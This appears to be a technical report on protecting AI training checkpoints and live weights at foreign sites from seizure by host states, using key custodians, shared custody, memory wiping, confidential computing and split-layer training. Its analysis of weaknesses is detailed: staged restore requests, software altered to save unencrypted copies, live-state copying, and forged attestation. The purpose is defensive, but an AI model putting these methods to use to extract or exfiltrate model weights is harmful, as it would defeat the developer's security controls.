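A host state can keep seized drives for decades and wait for better computers. The main concern is a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet. It would do little against AES, because the best known quantum search would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key. But it could use a method that Peter Shor published in 1994 to calculate a secret key from the matching public key. In the toy example, that means finding the custodian's secret 6 from the published 8, and a large quantum computer could do the same with numbers of realistic size.

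The large clouds' external key services are fairly well protected against quantum computers. AWS accepts only 256-bit AES keys from the customer's key manager, so a quantum computer would not easily decrypt the data keys on a seized drive. Write-only checkpoints, which are encrypted with a public key, are more exposed. Shor's algorithm, run on a quantum computer, would break the elliptic-curve encryption in libsodium's sealed boxes and the RSA and elliptic-curve key pairs that AWS offers. One stolen set of drives could then yield every checkpoint encrypted with the same public key.

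In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published a replacement, ML-KEM, a public-key method designed to resist quantum computers. Its strongest version adds 1,568 bytes per encrypted key, which is negligible next to a 14 TB checkpoint. A cautious developer would combine it with an elliptic-curve method, so that a captor would have to break both. The links between the site and the key custodian need the same protection, because a host state could record the traffic when a checkpoint is restored and extract the data key from it years later.

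Weights from a 2026 run will probably be of little use by the time anyone can do this. But they might still reveal something about the training data or the developer's methods, and the protection requires almost no extra resources.

### What the custodian costs the developer

A restore from an encrypted checkpoint has to wait for the custodian to release the data key, unless the key is still at the site. Llama 3's training run was interrupted once every 3.2 hours on average. At that rate, a run with 90 days of training time would have 675 interruptions. The waits would add up to 11 minutes if an automatic system released the key in one second, but 14 days if officials took half an hour to approve each release. Human approval is therefore practical only if most crashes don't require a stored checkpoint, as in systems that recover from copies in memory.

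An outage at the custodian has the same effect as a refusal. Microsoft makes customers responsible for the availability of their own HSM and proxy, and says that any disruption to them directly affects access to the data. A custodian close enough to the site for a fast connection may also fail in the same crisis, as the drone strikes on the UAE and Bahrain suggest.

Losing the custodian's key would be much worse than an outage, because neither AWS nor Google Cloud can recover data whose external key is gone. A healthy run could still continue, since the training state is in memory and the software can save a new checkpoint under a new key. The developer would lose the run only if the live state also disappeared before the software saved that checkpoint. The key needs the most protection after training is over and the machines have moved on to other work, because the encrypted files may then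 be the only copies.

Spare copies of the key reduce this risk. Thales, which makes HSMs, recommends in *AWS External Key Store Resources* using at least two key managers and two or more HSM partitions that copy keys to each other. For a multi-country run, the copies should be in different buildings and probably in different countries. Copying can also spread an accidental deletion to every device, and Microsoft warns that HSMs from other companies may lack a waiting period in which the owner can undo a deletion.

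The custodian's country also gains a veto over the run. The government of E could order the custodian to refuse every restore, or to open checkpoints for a government it favours. If E and A cooperated, they could read the checkpoint in A without help from the other three host states. An American developer might prefer a custodian in the United States, since the US government already has legal authority over the company. The countries that pay for sites abroad may object to letting Washington lock the results, which is a reason to divide the key among several countries.

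### Custody shared by several countries

The think tank Forethought proposes such a division in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), which describes a joint project of democratic governments to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founding member a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of those members agreed. *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the proposal, names Shamir's secret sharing as one possible method.

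Two thirds of nine members is six. If the project divided both the encrypted weights and the key among the members, as in Krawczyk's method, each would hold a 32-byte share of the key and, for the example's 2 TB of weights, a piece a third of a terabyte in size. Any six members could recover the weights, and any four could prevent this by refusing.

Forethought directs this protection mainly at the United States. Half of the project's computing would be on American soil, and the stated purpose of the encryption is to guard against American defection, such as a takeover of the data centres once they have produced the AI. In the project's ordinary voting, the United States could block any major decision, because it would have 52 percent of the votes and major decisions require a two-thirds majority. But it would be only one of nine key holders, so six others could technically open the weights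 over its objection.

The proposal calls for encryption "if technically feasible". Encrypting stored weights probably meets that condition, because the methods are decades old. The condition is much harder to meet for weights in use. While the model is training or answering prompts in an American data centre, its weights are readable in memory, so a government that took over the running machines would not need anyone's key share to read them.

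Forethought's proposal has a second safeguard, kill switches that would let the leaders of every founding member shut down the data centres. Both measures are needed to keep the weights unreadable. A working kill switch would cut the power and erase the readable weights in memory, but the copies on the drives would remain and would have to be encrypted. A government planning a takeover would probably disable the switches first, so they would have to be hard to reach from inside the building.

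Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches, and suggests that each founding member could instead own a fixed fraction of the GPUs, which it could destroy. If the other members destroyed theirs, the American-owned GPUs would still be running, and in a replicated layout they could hold a whole model. Forethought calls the text a work in progress that it does not plan to pursue, and the author is now more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. The proposal is best read as a sketch of who should hold the shares, because the engineering still has to be done.

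If six members agree to decrypt a checkpoint and send their shares to one computer, that computer reassembles the key, and whoever controls the computer can decrypt everything else encrypted with the same key. The project could use a different key for each checkpoint or use threshold decryption, in which each member's hardware security module performs part of the calculation and nobody ever holds the whole key.

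Microsoft already lets a customer divide authority to recover its HSM cluster among several key holders, so that no single person can act alone. Such recoveries are rare, however, and six governments could not approve 675 restores in 90 days by hand. They would have to automate routine approvals and review only unusual events themselves.

### An ordinary-looking restore request

Suppose the government of A orders the site's operator to obtain a readable checkpoint and to keep the order secret. The staff stop the machines, report a power fault and ask the custodian to release the data key for the latest checkpoint. They use their normal credentials, software and network address. The custodian has no technical reason to refuse, and within minutes officials at the site can read the full 14 TB.

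The reason codes on key requests don't solve this. Google Cloud can attach a code to each request, and the customer's key manager can approve or refuse the request based on it. Google Cloud says that in some packages for governments and regulated customers, only the external key manager enforces these rules. This lets a custodian refuse requests from Google's own staff. But a compelled restore would probably carry the code for customer access, and Google Cloud notes that refusing requests with that code makes the service unavailable.

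A stronger defence is to require several approvers, at least some of them outside A. The proxy in AWS's service can already apply its own rules about who may do what and when, so a developer could program it to wait for two or three approvals from abroad. The approvers could ask the other three sites whether A really dropped out of the run. But the staff in A can cause a real fault by switching off the machines, and calling them proves little if they have been ordered to lie. The approvers may have to send someone they trust to the site, or wait.

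In the replicated layout, the other three sites could go on training if the custodian withheld the key from A for two days while an inspector travelled there. The run would lose a quarter of its computing for those two days, which is only half a day's work. In the split layout, no other site has A's layers in memory, so all four sites would stand idle unless another country had a copy of A's quarter of the model and enough GPUs to take over its work. A developer with a split layout will therefore be under much more pressure to approve quickly.

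The custodian can also demand attestation, a signed report of which device and software are running, before it releases a key. AWS describes a procedure for virtual drives that already ties keys to particular machines. The key service encrypts the data key so that only one named server can open it, so an operator could not forward that key to a government computer. This does not show what the server will do with the checkpoint once it is in memory. Attestation helps with that only as far as the hardware is trustworthy.

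Even if the custodian limits restores to one checkpoint release per month for each site, a compelled operator can use that release to obtain a complete model. The limit only prevents the operator from getting a newer one every 33 minutes. Limiting the content of each release is more useful in the split layout, where the custodian can give A only the keys to A's quarter of the checkpoint.

The developer should require the same approvals before any site abroad sends its live state to A, because the recovery procedure in Decoupled DiLoCo needs no key from the custodian.

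Over a longer period, the operator can change the software, without asking for a restore, so that the site keeps each data key or writes an unencrypted copy just before encryption. Write-only encryption reliably protects checkpoints saved before the order if the site erased their data keys, but it protects later ones only if the developer can detect the altered software from abroad.

### Digital embassies and contracts

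Because encryption is weakest against legal orders, a developer might also seek legal protection. One model is the digital embassy, which the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes as a secure digital space in a host country where a guest's data and computing stay under the guest's law. Estonia pioneered the idea after large cyberattacks in 2007, and in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its essential government records there. Monaco signed a similar one with Luxembourg in 2021.

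Host states can also grant this protection through their own laws. Bahrain has a law that lets foreign jurisdictions apply their laws to designated cloud environments, and Saudi Arabia has drafted one with three kinds of hubs for foreign data and services. Such a law could cover a training run more easily than a treaty about government records, but the host state can more easily change it on its own.

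A digital embassy agreement would directly address the compelled restore. If it put the site's data beyond the reach of local authorities, an order to the operator would be unlawful, and the operator could cite the agreement in refusing. But the agreement works only if the host state honours it. The World Economic Forum says that digital embassies depend on sustained political will and mutual confidence, and both are likely to be scarce in a dispute serious enough for a government to consider seizing a site.

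Contracts between companies also offer limited protection. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) examines the partnership between Microsoft and G42, an AI company aligned with the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Their agreement provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts, but compensation would not retrieve copied weights. Chavez warns more generally that without clear legal foundations, a host nation's sovereignty over physical assets may override American influence over them. Microsoft has also considered a technical "vault-within-a-vault" that would isolate access to advanced chips and model weights.

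Law and encryption can support each other. The World Economic Forum's principles for digital embassies include permission to use end-to-end encryption without intermediary keys, which presumably means that no party in between would hold a key. Without that permission, some governments might demand a copy of the custodian's key as a condition for hosting the site. A host state that has agreed not to demand a copy can still break the agreement later, but by then the checkpoints on its soil are encrypted and it doesn't have the key.

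## State in GPU and host memory

A key custodian abroad can keep every checkpoint in country A unreadable, but the site in A needs unencrypted weights to train. In the replicated layout, it computes with the whole model at every step, so during the run its memory holds all 2 TB of working weights and normally the other 12 TB of the training state. Seizing the site while it is running would capture a complete model even if the developer stored no checkpoints in A.

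In the intermediate memory-saving arrangement, every site still has all the working weights, so the host state can run the model. Rajbhandari and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which each site would keep a quarter of the working weights, fetch the rest from abroad one layer at a time, and discard each layer after use. Officials who froze such a site would find little more than a quarter of the model. But the whole model passes through the site in every step, so officials who controlled the software could copy all of it by letting the run continue for 20 seconds. The stricter version is also impractical between countries, because each site would have to fetch 1.5 TB twice per step, which requires 1,200 Gbit/s.

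A site's memory therefore holds the complete live state unless the developer divides the computation itself, as in the split layout. With the replicated layout, the developer has to erase the memory before the host state can copy it, or use hardware that stops the host state from reading it.

### What memory holds during a step

A training step has two phases. In the first, the GPUs read the weights and build up activations (the intermediate results of each layer) and gradients. In the second, the optimizer changes the weights and running averages. *Leto* (October 2026), a recovery system from the University of Texas at Austin, gives timings of 12.6 seconds for the first phase and 0.05 seconds for the second, for a model of 6.9 billion parameters. The weights and running averages therefore did not change during 99.6 percent of the step. If the proportions are similar in the example run, machines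 that stop at a random moment will almost always hold weights and running averages that all belong to the same step.

The table lists what the site in A has in memory under the replicated layout. The sizes are for one copy of the model, though a large site usually trains several copies at once.

| Item | Where it is | Size | Use to the host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | GPU memory | 2 TB | Runs the model |
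| Master weights and running averages | GPU memory, or host memory in some systems | 12 TB | With the weights, continues training exactly |
| Gradients | GPU memory | 2 TB | Little, and they last only one step |
| Activations | GPU memory | Depends on the batch | Little, apart from traces of the training data |
| Checkpoint copies waiting for a write to disk | Host memory | Up to 14 TB each | Same as a stored checkpoint |
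| Spare copies for crash recovery | Host memory | Up to 14 TB | Same as a stored checkpoint |
| Training program and settings | Both | Gigabytes | Shows how the developer trains |
| Data keys and network credentials | Host memory | Kilobytes | May open stored checkpoints or obtain the live state of another site |

The last row could matter more than its size suggests, because the site needs its network credentials all the time. If the site erases its data keys after each save, a captor finds at most the key for a save in progress.

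The example's 14 TB training state would fit in the GPU memory of a single rack of current hardware. NVIDIA's datasheet for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, lists 20.7 TB of GPU memory and 54 TB of host memory, and the host memory could store three more copies. For a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA gives 12 petabytes of GPU memory, more than 850 times the example's training state. A host state that wanted to keep the model would need to keep running only the machines that held one complete copy.

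Copying the live state is easy with the operator's credentials, because the training software does it at every save. If 1,000 servers each hold 14 GB and copy it out of GPU memory at 10 GB per second, they finish in under two seconds. Without credentials, technicians would have to gain control of the running machines without restarting them, which could take hours or fail.

### What a power cut erases

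Host memory and GPU memory store each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the hardware refreshes it many times a second. When the power stops, most of the contents disappear within seconds. Security researchers showed in 2008 that very cold memory chips can retain data for minutes, long enough for someone to read them in another machine. This is a risk mainly for host memory, which often comes in removable modules, whereas GPU memory is in the same package as the processor. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) reports that when an H100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2022, resets to change its security mode, it blocks access to its memory until the firmware has overwritten it.

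Batteries and generators keep a data centre's servers running when the grid fails, so a developer that relies on a power cut to erase memory must be able to switch off the racks themselves. Operating systems can also write part of memory to disk when memory runs short or a program crashes, and those files survive a power cut. The developer should turn both features off or encrypt the files.

### Leto and state that survives a crash

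Normally, when a training program stops, the operating system and the GPU driver free its memory, and the run has to load a checkpoint. This is wasteful if the hardware still works. *Leto* cites a report on 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the programs could fix 73 percent of failures.

Leto therefore keeps the training state separate from the training program. On each server, a small program called the state manager owns the memory that contains the weights and optimizer values. A second training program, the shadow, waits with its connections already prepared. If the first training program crashes, the shadow attaches to the memory and continues, repeating at most the interrupted step.

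A failure during an update would leave some weights new and others old, so Leto updates the state in small chunks and keeps the old version of each chunk until the new one is complete. It also protects against damaged memory with a Reed-Solomon code of the kind described earlier. For every 1,024 pages of GPU memory, it keeps 16 parity pages in host memory and one more page that protects the parities. In the example, that would add about 230 GB to the 14 TB.

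In tests on clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, the system recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best alternative for each model. The crash-proof updates lengthened each step by only 0.6 percent. Developers have good reason to want software like this, particularly since a simulated cluster of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every ten minutes still spent more than 95 percent of its time on useful training.

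The same features also make quick erasure harder. The tests simulated a crash by forcibly ending a training program, which is also the first thing an operator might try when officials enter the building. Under Leto, the weights would stay in GPU memory and the shadow would resume training within seconds. Erasing a few pages would also fail, because the software can rebuild up to 16 pages in every group of 1,024. A power cut still erases everything, because both the state and its parities are in volatile memory. Without a power cut, the developer needs a separate command that stops the shadow and makes the state manager overwrite its memory.

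### Clearing memory on purpose

Deliberately clearing memory has the same result as a power-off seizure, and it is fast. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and can write more than 3 TB per second, so it could overwrite all of it in less than a tenth of a second. Host memory is slower. The larger servers in the Leto tests have about 1.2 TB each, which would take about six seconds to overwrite at 200 GB per second. All servers can do this at the same time. But the command must reach every copy, including the checkpoint buffers and the spare copies in other machines' memory. The developer must also stop the other sites from sending the training state back, since recovery in Decoupled DiLoCo would otherwise restore it.

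Deciding to clear the memory takes longer than clearing it. Local staff can act first, but officials may already be in the room, and destroying data after a legal order could be a crime. The developer abroad doesn't face that danger and could send the command as soon as it noticed something unusual at the site. A host state that expected a remote command would cut the network cables before entering.

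To cover that case, the machines could clear themselves if they stopped receiving a signed message from abroad. The developer has to choose how long they wait. Suppose the link to A fails once a week on average, and the outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five minutes. The chance that an outage lasts longer than *T* minutes is e^(−T/5). After a false alarm, the site reloads 14 TB from another country, which takes 6.2 hours over a 5 Gbit/s link. The run lacks a quarter of its computing power during that time, so it loses about an hour and a half of work per false alarm.

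| Waiting time before the machines clear themselves | Expected false alarms at the site in 90 days | Work lost by the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10.5 | 16 hours |
| 5 minutes | 4.7 | 7 hours |
| 10 minutes | 1.7 | 3 hours |
| 30 minutes | 0.03 | 3 minutes |

With these figures, a ten-minute timer loses about 0.1 percent of the run per site, which most developers could accept. But officials who have the operator's credentials can copy the live state in seconds, before the timer runs out. The timer helps against a captor who has to break into the machines first, but not against an operator under a secret order, who would keep the link up and the messages arriving.

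A false alarm at all four sites, which a faulty command from the developer could cause, would be much worse, because no site would have a live copy to share and the run would have to restart from a stored checkpoint. The more readily sites clear their memory, the more the run needs encrypted checkpoints. In the split layout, a false alarm at even one site stops the whole run.

### How confidential computing protects a running site

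Confidential computing could make haste less necessary, because it is designed to keep the people who run a machine from reading the programs on it. A developer could use it in country A as follows:

1. The site's central processor starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and encrypts its memory with a key that exists only inside the chip. Data is readable within the processor but not in the memory modules.
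2. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret key by the kind of exchange shown in the toy example with powers of 5. They use it to encrypt everything that passes between them.
3. The custodian in country E sends a new random number. The GPU returns a report that contains this number and describes its firmware and settings, and signs it. The signature can be traced to a secret that NVIDIA burned into that chip during manufacture. The central processor signs a similar report about the software in the virtual machine.
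4. The custodian checks the signatures, the random number and NVIDIA's list of revoked certificates. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old report.
5. If everything matches, the custodian releases the checkpoint's data key into the protected memory.

The third and fourth steps are attestation. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture in which the model's provider holds the decryption keys and releases them only after attestation succeeds. An NVIDIA technical blog post describes a similar design for software containers, in which a key broker releases the keys. Both designs are meant for running finished models on a customer's premises, but a training site could follow the same sequence.

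Confidential mode makes a live seizure considerably harder. Servers normally have a small management computer with its own network connection that lets technicians control nearly everything. According to Nertney, an H100 in confidential mode blocks the management paths that could expose a user's data and disables a common debugging port. Officials who restart the machines would lose the keys, which disappear when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets. They might also try switching the GPU to NVIDIA's debugging mode, but it would then fail attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

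With write-only checkpoints, a compelled operator can still change the software to save an extra, unencrypted copy. Attestation also addresses this weakness, because the changed software would produce a different measurement and the custodian would refuse to release the key. The protection depends on what the approved software allows. If local staff can log in to the virtual machine, they can save a readable checkpoint and the attestation report will still be valid. To prevent this, the developer would have to build the software without a login for local staff and administer it entirely from abroad.

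### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

Central processors with these features encrypt host memory, but sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that Blackwell and its predecessor, Hopper, keep the weights unencrypted in GPU memory and only control which programs can read them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) agrees about the H100, a Hopper GPU, but says that the Blackwell-generation B100 "address[es] these issues", without giving a source or a test.

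*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which examines the H100's protections, states that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory for the GPU to process them. Nertney mentions keys for encrypting "GPU memories", but in the more detailed account the encryption takes place where data enters and leaves the GPU.

The most informative document on Blackwell is NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025. NVIDIA says there that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its traffic with external memory, but does not say this about the B200, the type of GPU that developers use in large training clusters. A plausible reason is that the RTX PRO 6000's memory is in separate chips on the circuit board, where someone could attach a probe to the wires, while the B200's memory is inside the same package as the processor.

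The B200 most likely keeps weights unencrypted in GPU memory, behind access controls, though NVIDIA's notes do not say so outright. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says in its introduction that B200 weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. But its list of what the system encrypts includes only transfers between processor and GPU, commands to the GPU, and traffic between GPUs, and it reports that GPU memory worked at full speed in confidential mode. The paper assumes the security works and measures only its effect on performance.

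| Hardware | Largest protected group | Links between its GPUs | Contents of GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 GPUs | Not encrypted | Plain |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1 GPU (August 2025) | None in the group | Encrypted |
| B200 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Probably plain |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Protected, but by an unspecified method |

The B200's group of eight comes from a later NVIDIA blog post. In August 2025, confidential mode still allowed only one B200 per virtual machine.

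Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, mainly extends the protected area. NVIDIA says it is the first generation with a protected environment the size of a rack. According to NVIDIA's product page, this environment covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them, and protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean encryption or access control. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus, but a press summary is weak evidence about the wires inside a GPU package.

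Rubin's other addition, Confidential Bare Metal, could suit a training site abroad even better. It lets an AI developer run and verify the machines itself, without a virtual machine, while the infrastructure's owner remains outside the protected area. In the example, the operator in A would provide the building, power and cooling, and the developer would control the software from abroad.

### What the protection costs in training

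NVIDIA's claim of up to 98 percent of normal speed applies to answering prompts, while Asad and Grunseid measured training on one server with eight B200 GPUs.

| Model | Normal step | Confidential step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

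A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each piece of text. In all three cases, the calculations ran at normal speed, and encrypting the traffic between GPUs caused the entire slowdown. A slowdown of 11 to 13 percent would add 10 to 12 days to the example's 90-day run. That is a substantial delay, but a developer with good reason to fear a seizure might accept it.

The slowdown could be much larger for a run on thousands of servers. Training clusters normally move data directly between GPUs and the network, which NVIDIA's release notes list as incompatible with confidential computing. Data must instead pass through the central processors at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second for confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary ones. At those rates, an exchange that normally takes one second of a 20-second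 training step would take 13 seconds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They expect TDISP, a new standard for attaching devices, to allow direct transfers when both the GPU and the network card support it, but their equipment did not.

Vera Rubin puts 72 GPUs in one protected group, which reduces the problem by keeping more of the traffic inside a rack. A full-size training run would still need links between many racks, and no one has published measurements of such a run in confidential mode.

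### When the adversary owns the building

Cloud customers use confidential computing mainly to protect data from curious staff and hackers. A government that controls the building is a much stronger attacker because it can open the machines, attach equipment to them, bring in specialists, and keep trying for months.

The manufacturers do not promise protection against this. Nertney lists simple physical attacks, such as recording traffic between chips, among the threats that the H100 should withstand, but leaves out sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues describe the same limit and note that opening a GPU package to probe its memory is technically difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. A host state with many identical GPUs could practise on spare ones, but it would still have to succeed on a running machine that contained the weights.

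Attacking the central processor is probably easier. The virtual machine handles the data before it reaches the GPU and controls the GPU's settings, so breaking into it defeats the GPU's protection too. Gu and colleagues list twelve studies that found flaws in the AMD and Intel versions of this technology. The manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, but some attacks don't depend on faulty software. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret attestation keys from current Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such a key can sign a report that falsely describes an unprotected machine as protected.

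Attestation therefore gives the custodian much weaker assurance in a building that the adversary controls. A valid signature shows that somebody has a key from a genuine chip, but not where the chip is or whether anyone has tampered with the server around it. The developer can make forgery harder by accepting reports only from chips it installed, identified by serial number, and it can use inspectors, seals or cameras to detect opened machines. All of these measures require some cooperation from the host state.

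The protection works much better against a sudden seizure than against a prepared one. Officials who arrive without warning have to defeat the hardware while the machines keep running, and a mistake erases the keys. An operator under a secret order can tamper with one server out of thousands, report it as broken during the work, and then return it to the run. In the replicated layout, the developer should also prevent any single server from receiving a whole copy of the model, so that tampering with one server exposes only part of it.

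Jain and colleagues propose a lighter-weight defense for models that are answering prompts. Their software scatters and shuffles the weights in GPU memory, so that someone who copies the raw memory does not know their order. They say the aim is to make the attack harder, not to keep the weights secret. They exclude attackers who control the operating system and leave training to later work. The defense would not delay a captor who can read the software's record of where the weights are.

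### The split layout over long distances

In the split layout, the site in A never has more than its own 3.5 TB in memory, even if confidential computing fails completely. To turn its quarter of the layers into a working model, the host state would have to train the missing 750 billion parameters, which would probably take a large share of the original run's computing. However, the split layout is difficult to run between countries.

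Each site has to pass its activations to the next site and receive gradients back. For every token, meaning a word or part of a word, the message is a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. With 2 bytes per number, the traffic in each direction during one step is

2 × width × tokens per step

A conventional model with 128 layers and a width of 25,600 has about 1 trillion parameters. Suppose the example run trains a model of this shape and processes 10 million tokens in each 20-second step. Mixture-of-experts models can be much narrower. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also has about 1 trillion parameters but a width of 7,168.

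| Model | Data per step, each way | Link speed needed at each border | With 99% compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 25,600 | 512 GB | 205 Gbit/s | 2 Gbit/s |
| Width 7,168 | 143 GB | 57 Gbit/s | 0.6 Gbit/s |

Without compression, the wider model would need about 40 to 100 times the speed that Google reported between its US regions. A developer could still rent a dedicated 400 Gbit/s fibre connection, which would cost little compared with four large data centres, so bandwidth adds expense but does not rule out the split layout.

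Delays are a smaller problem. The sites work like an assembly line, so the last one waits until the first piece of a batch reaches it. If there are four sites and the software cuts each batch into *m* pieces, each site is idle for 3/(*m* + 3) of the time, or 4.5 percent for 64 pieces. A delay of 50 milliseconds at each border adds 0.3 seconds to a step, because the first piece crosses three borders forward and three back. Confidential computing should also add little delay, because this method sends much less data between sites than other ways of dividing a model, which require constant exchanges.

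The traffic between stages of a split model is harder to compress than the exchanges between replicas. Replicas can exchange their updates less often, but a layer cannot begin without the results of the layer before it. Errors from compression also accumulate, because each stage computes with slightly wrong inputs and passes its own errors on. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues therefore called it an open question whether a split model could achieve similar savings.

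The strongest evidence that it can comes from Pluralis Research, a company that wants many participants to train a model together without any of them ever holding all of its weights. *Protocol Models* (2025) requires in advance that the activations and gradients sent between machines lie in a small subspace. For example, a list of 25,600 numbers might be a combination of only 256 fixed patterns. The sender then transmits the amount of each pattern, and the receiver, which already has the patterns, rebuilds the full list exactly, so errors do not build up from stage to stage. The drawback is that the model must learn within this restriction from the start.

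Pluralis reports compression of up to 99 percent. It trained models with billions of parameters over links as slow as 80 Mbit/s, and they learned as well per step as models trained in a data centre with 100 Gbit/s links. If the method worked equally well for the example, the split layout would fit on the 2 to 5 Gbit/s links in Google's experiment. That is a large extrapolation, because the example has at least a hundred times as many parameters, and nobody has shown that such a large model learns normally with this method. Dedicated fibre is the safer assumption for a run that starts in 2026.

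The split layout is also more fragile. A replica can train for minutes or hours while a link is down, but if one stage loses its link, all four stages have to stop at once. To continue without a pause after losing A, another site would need an up-to-date copy of A's layers in its own memory. Sending the layers there after every step would take 1,400 Gbit/s, and having the other site repeat A's calculations would double the computing. Either method would also give the state hosting that site half of the model. A developer would therefore probably keep A's layers abroad only as a stored checkpoint. After a seizure, the other sites would have to make room for those layers, return to that checkpoint together and repeat the steps since.
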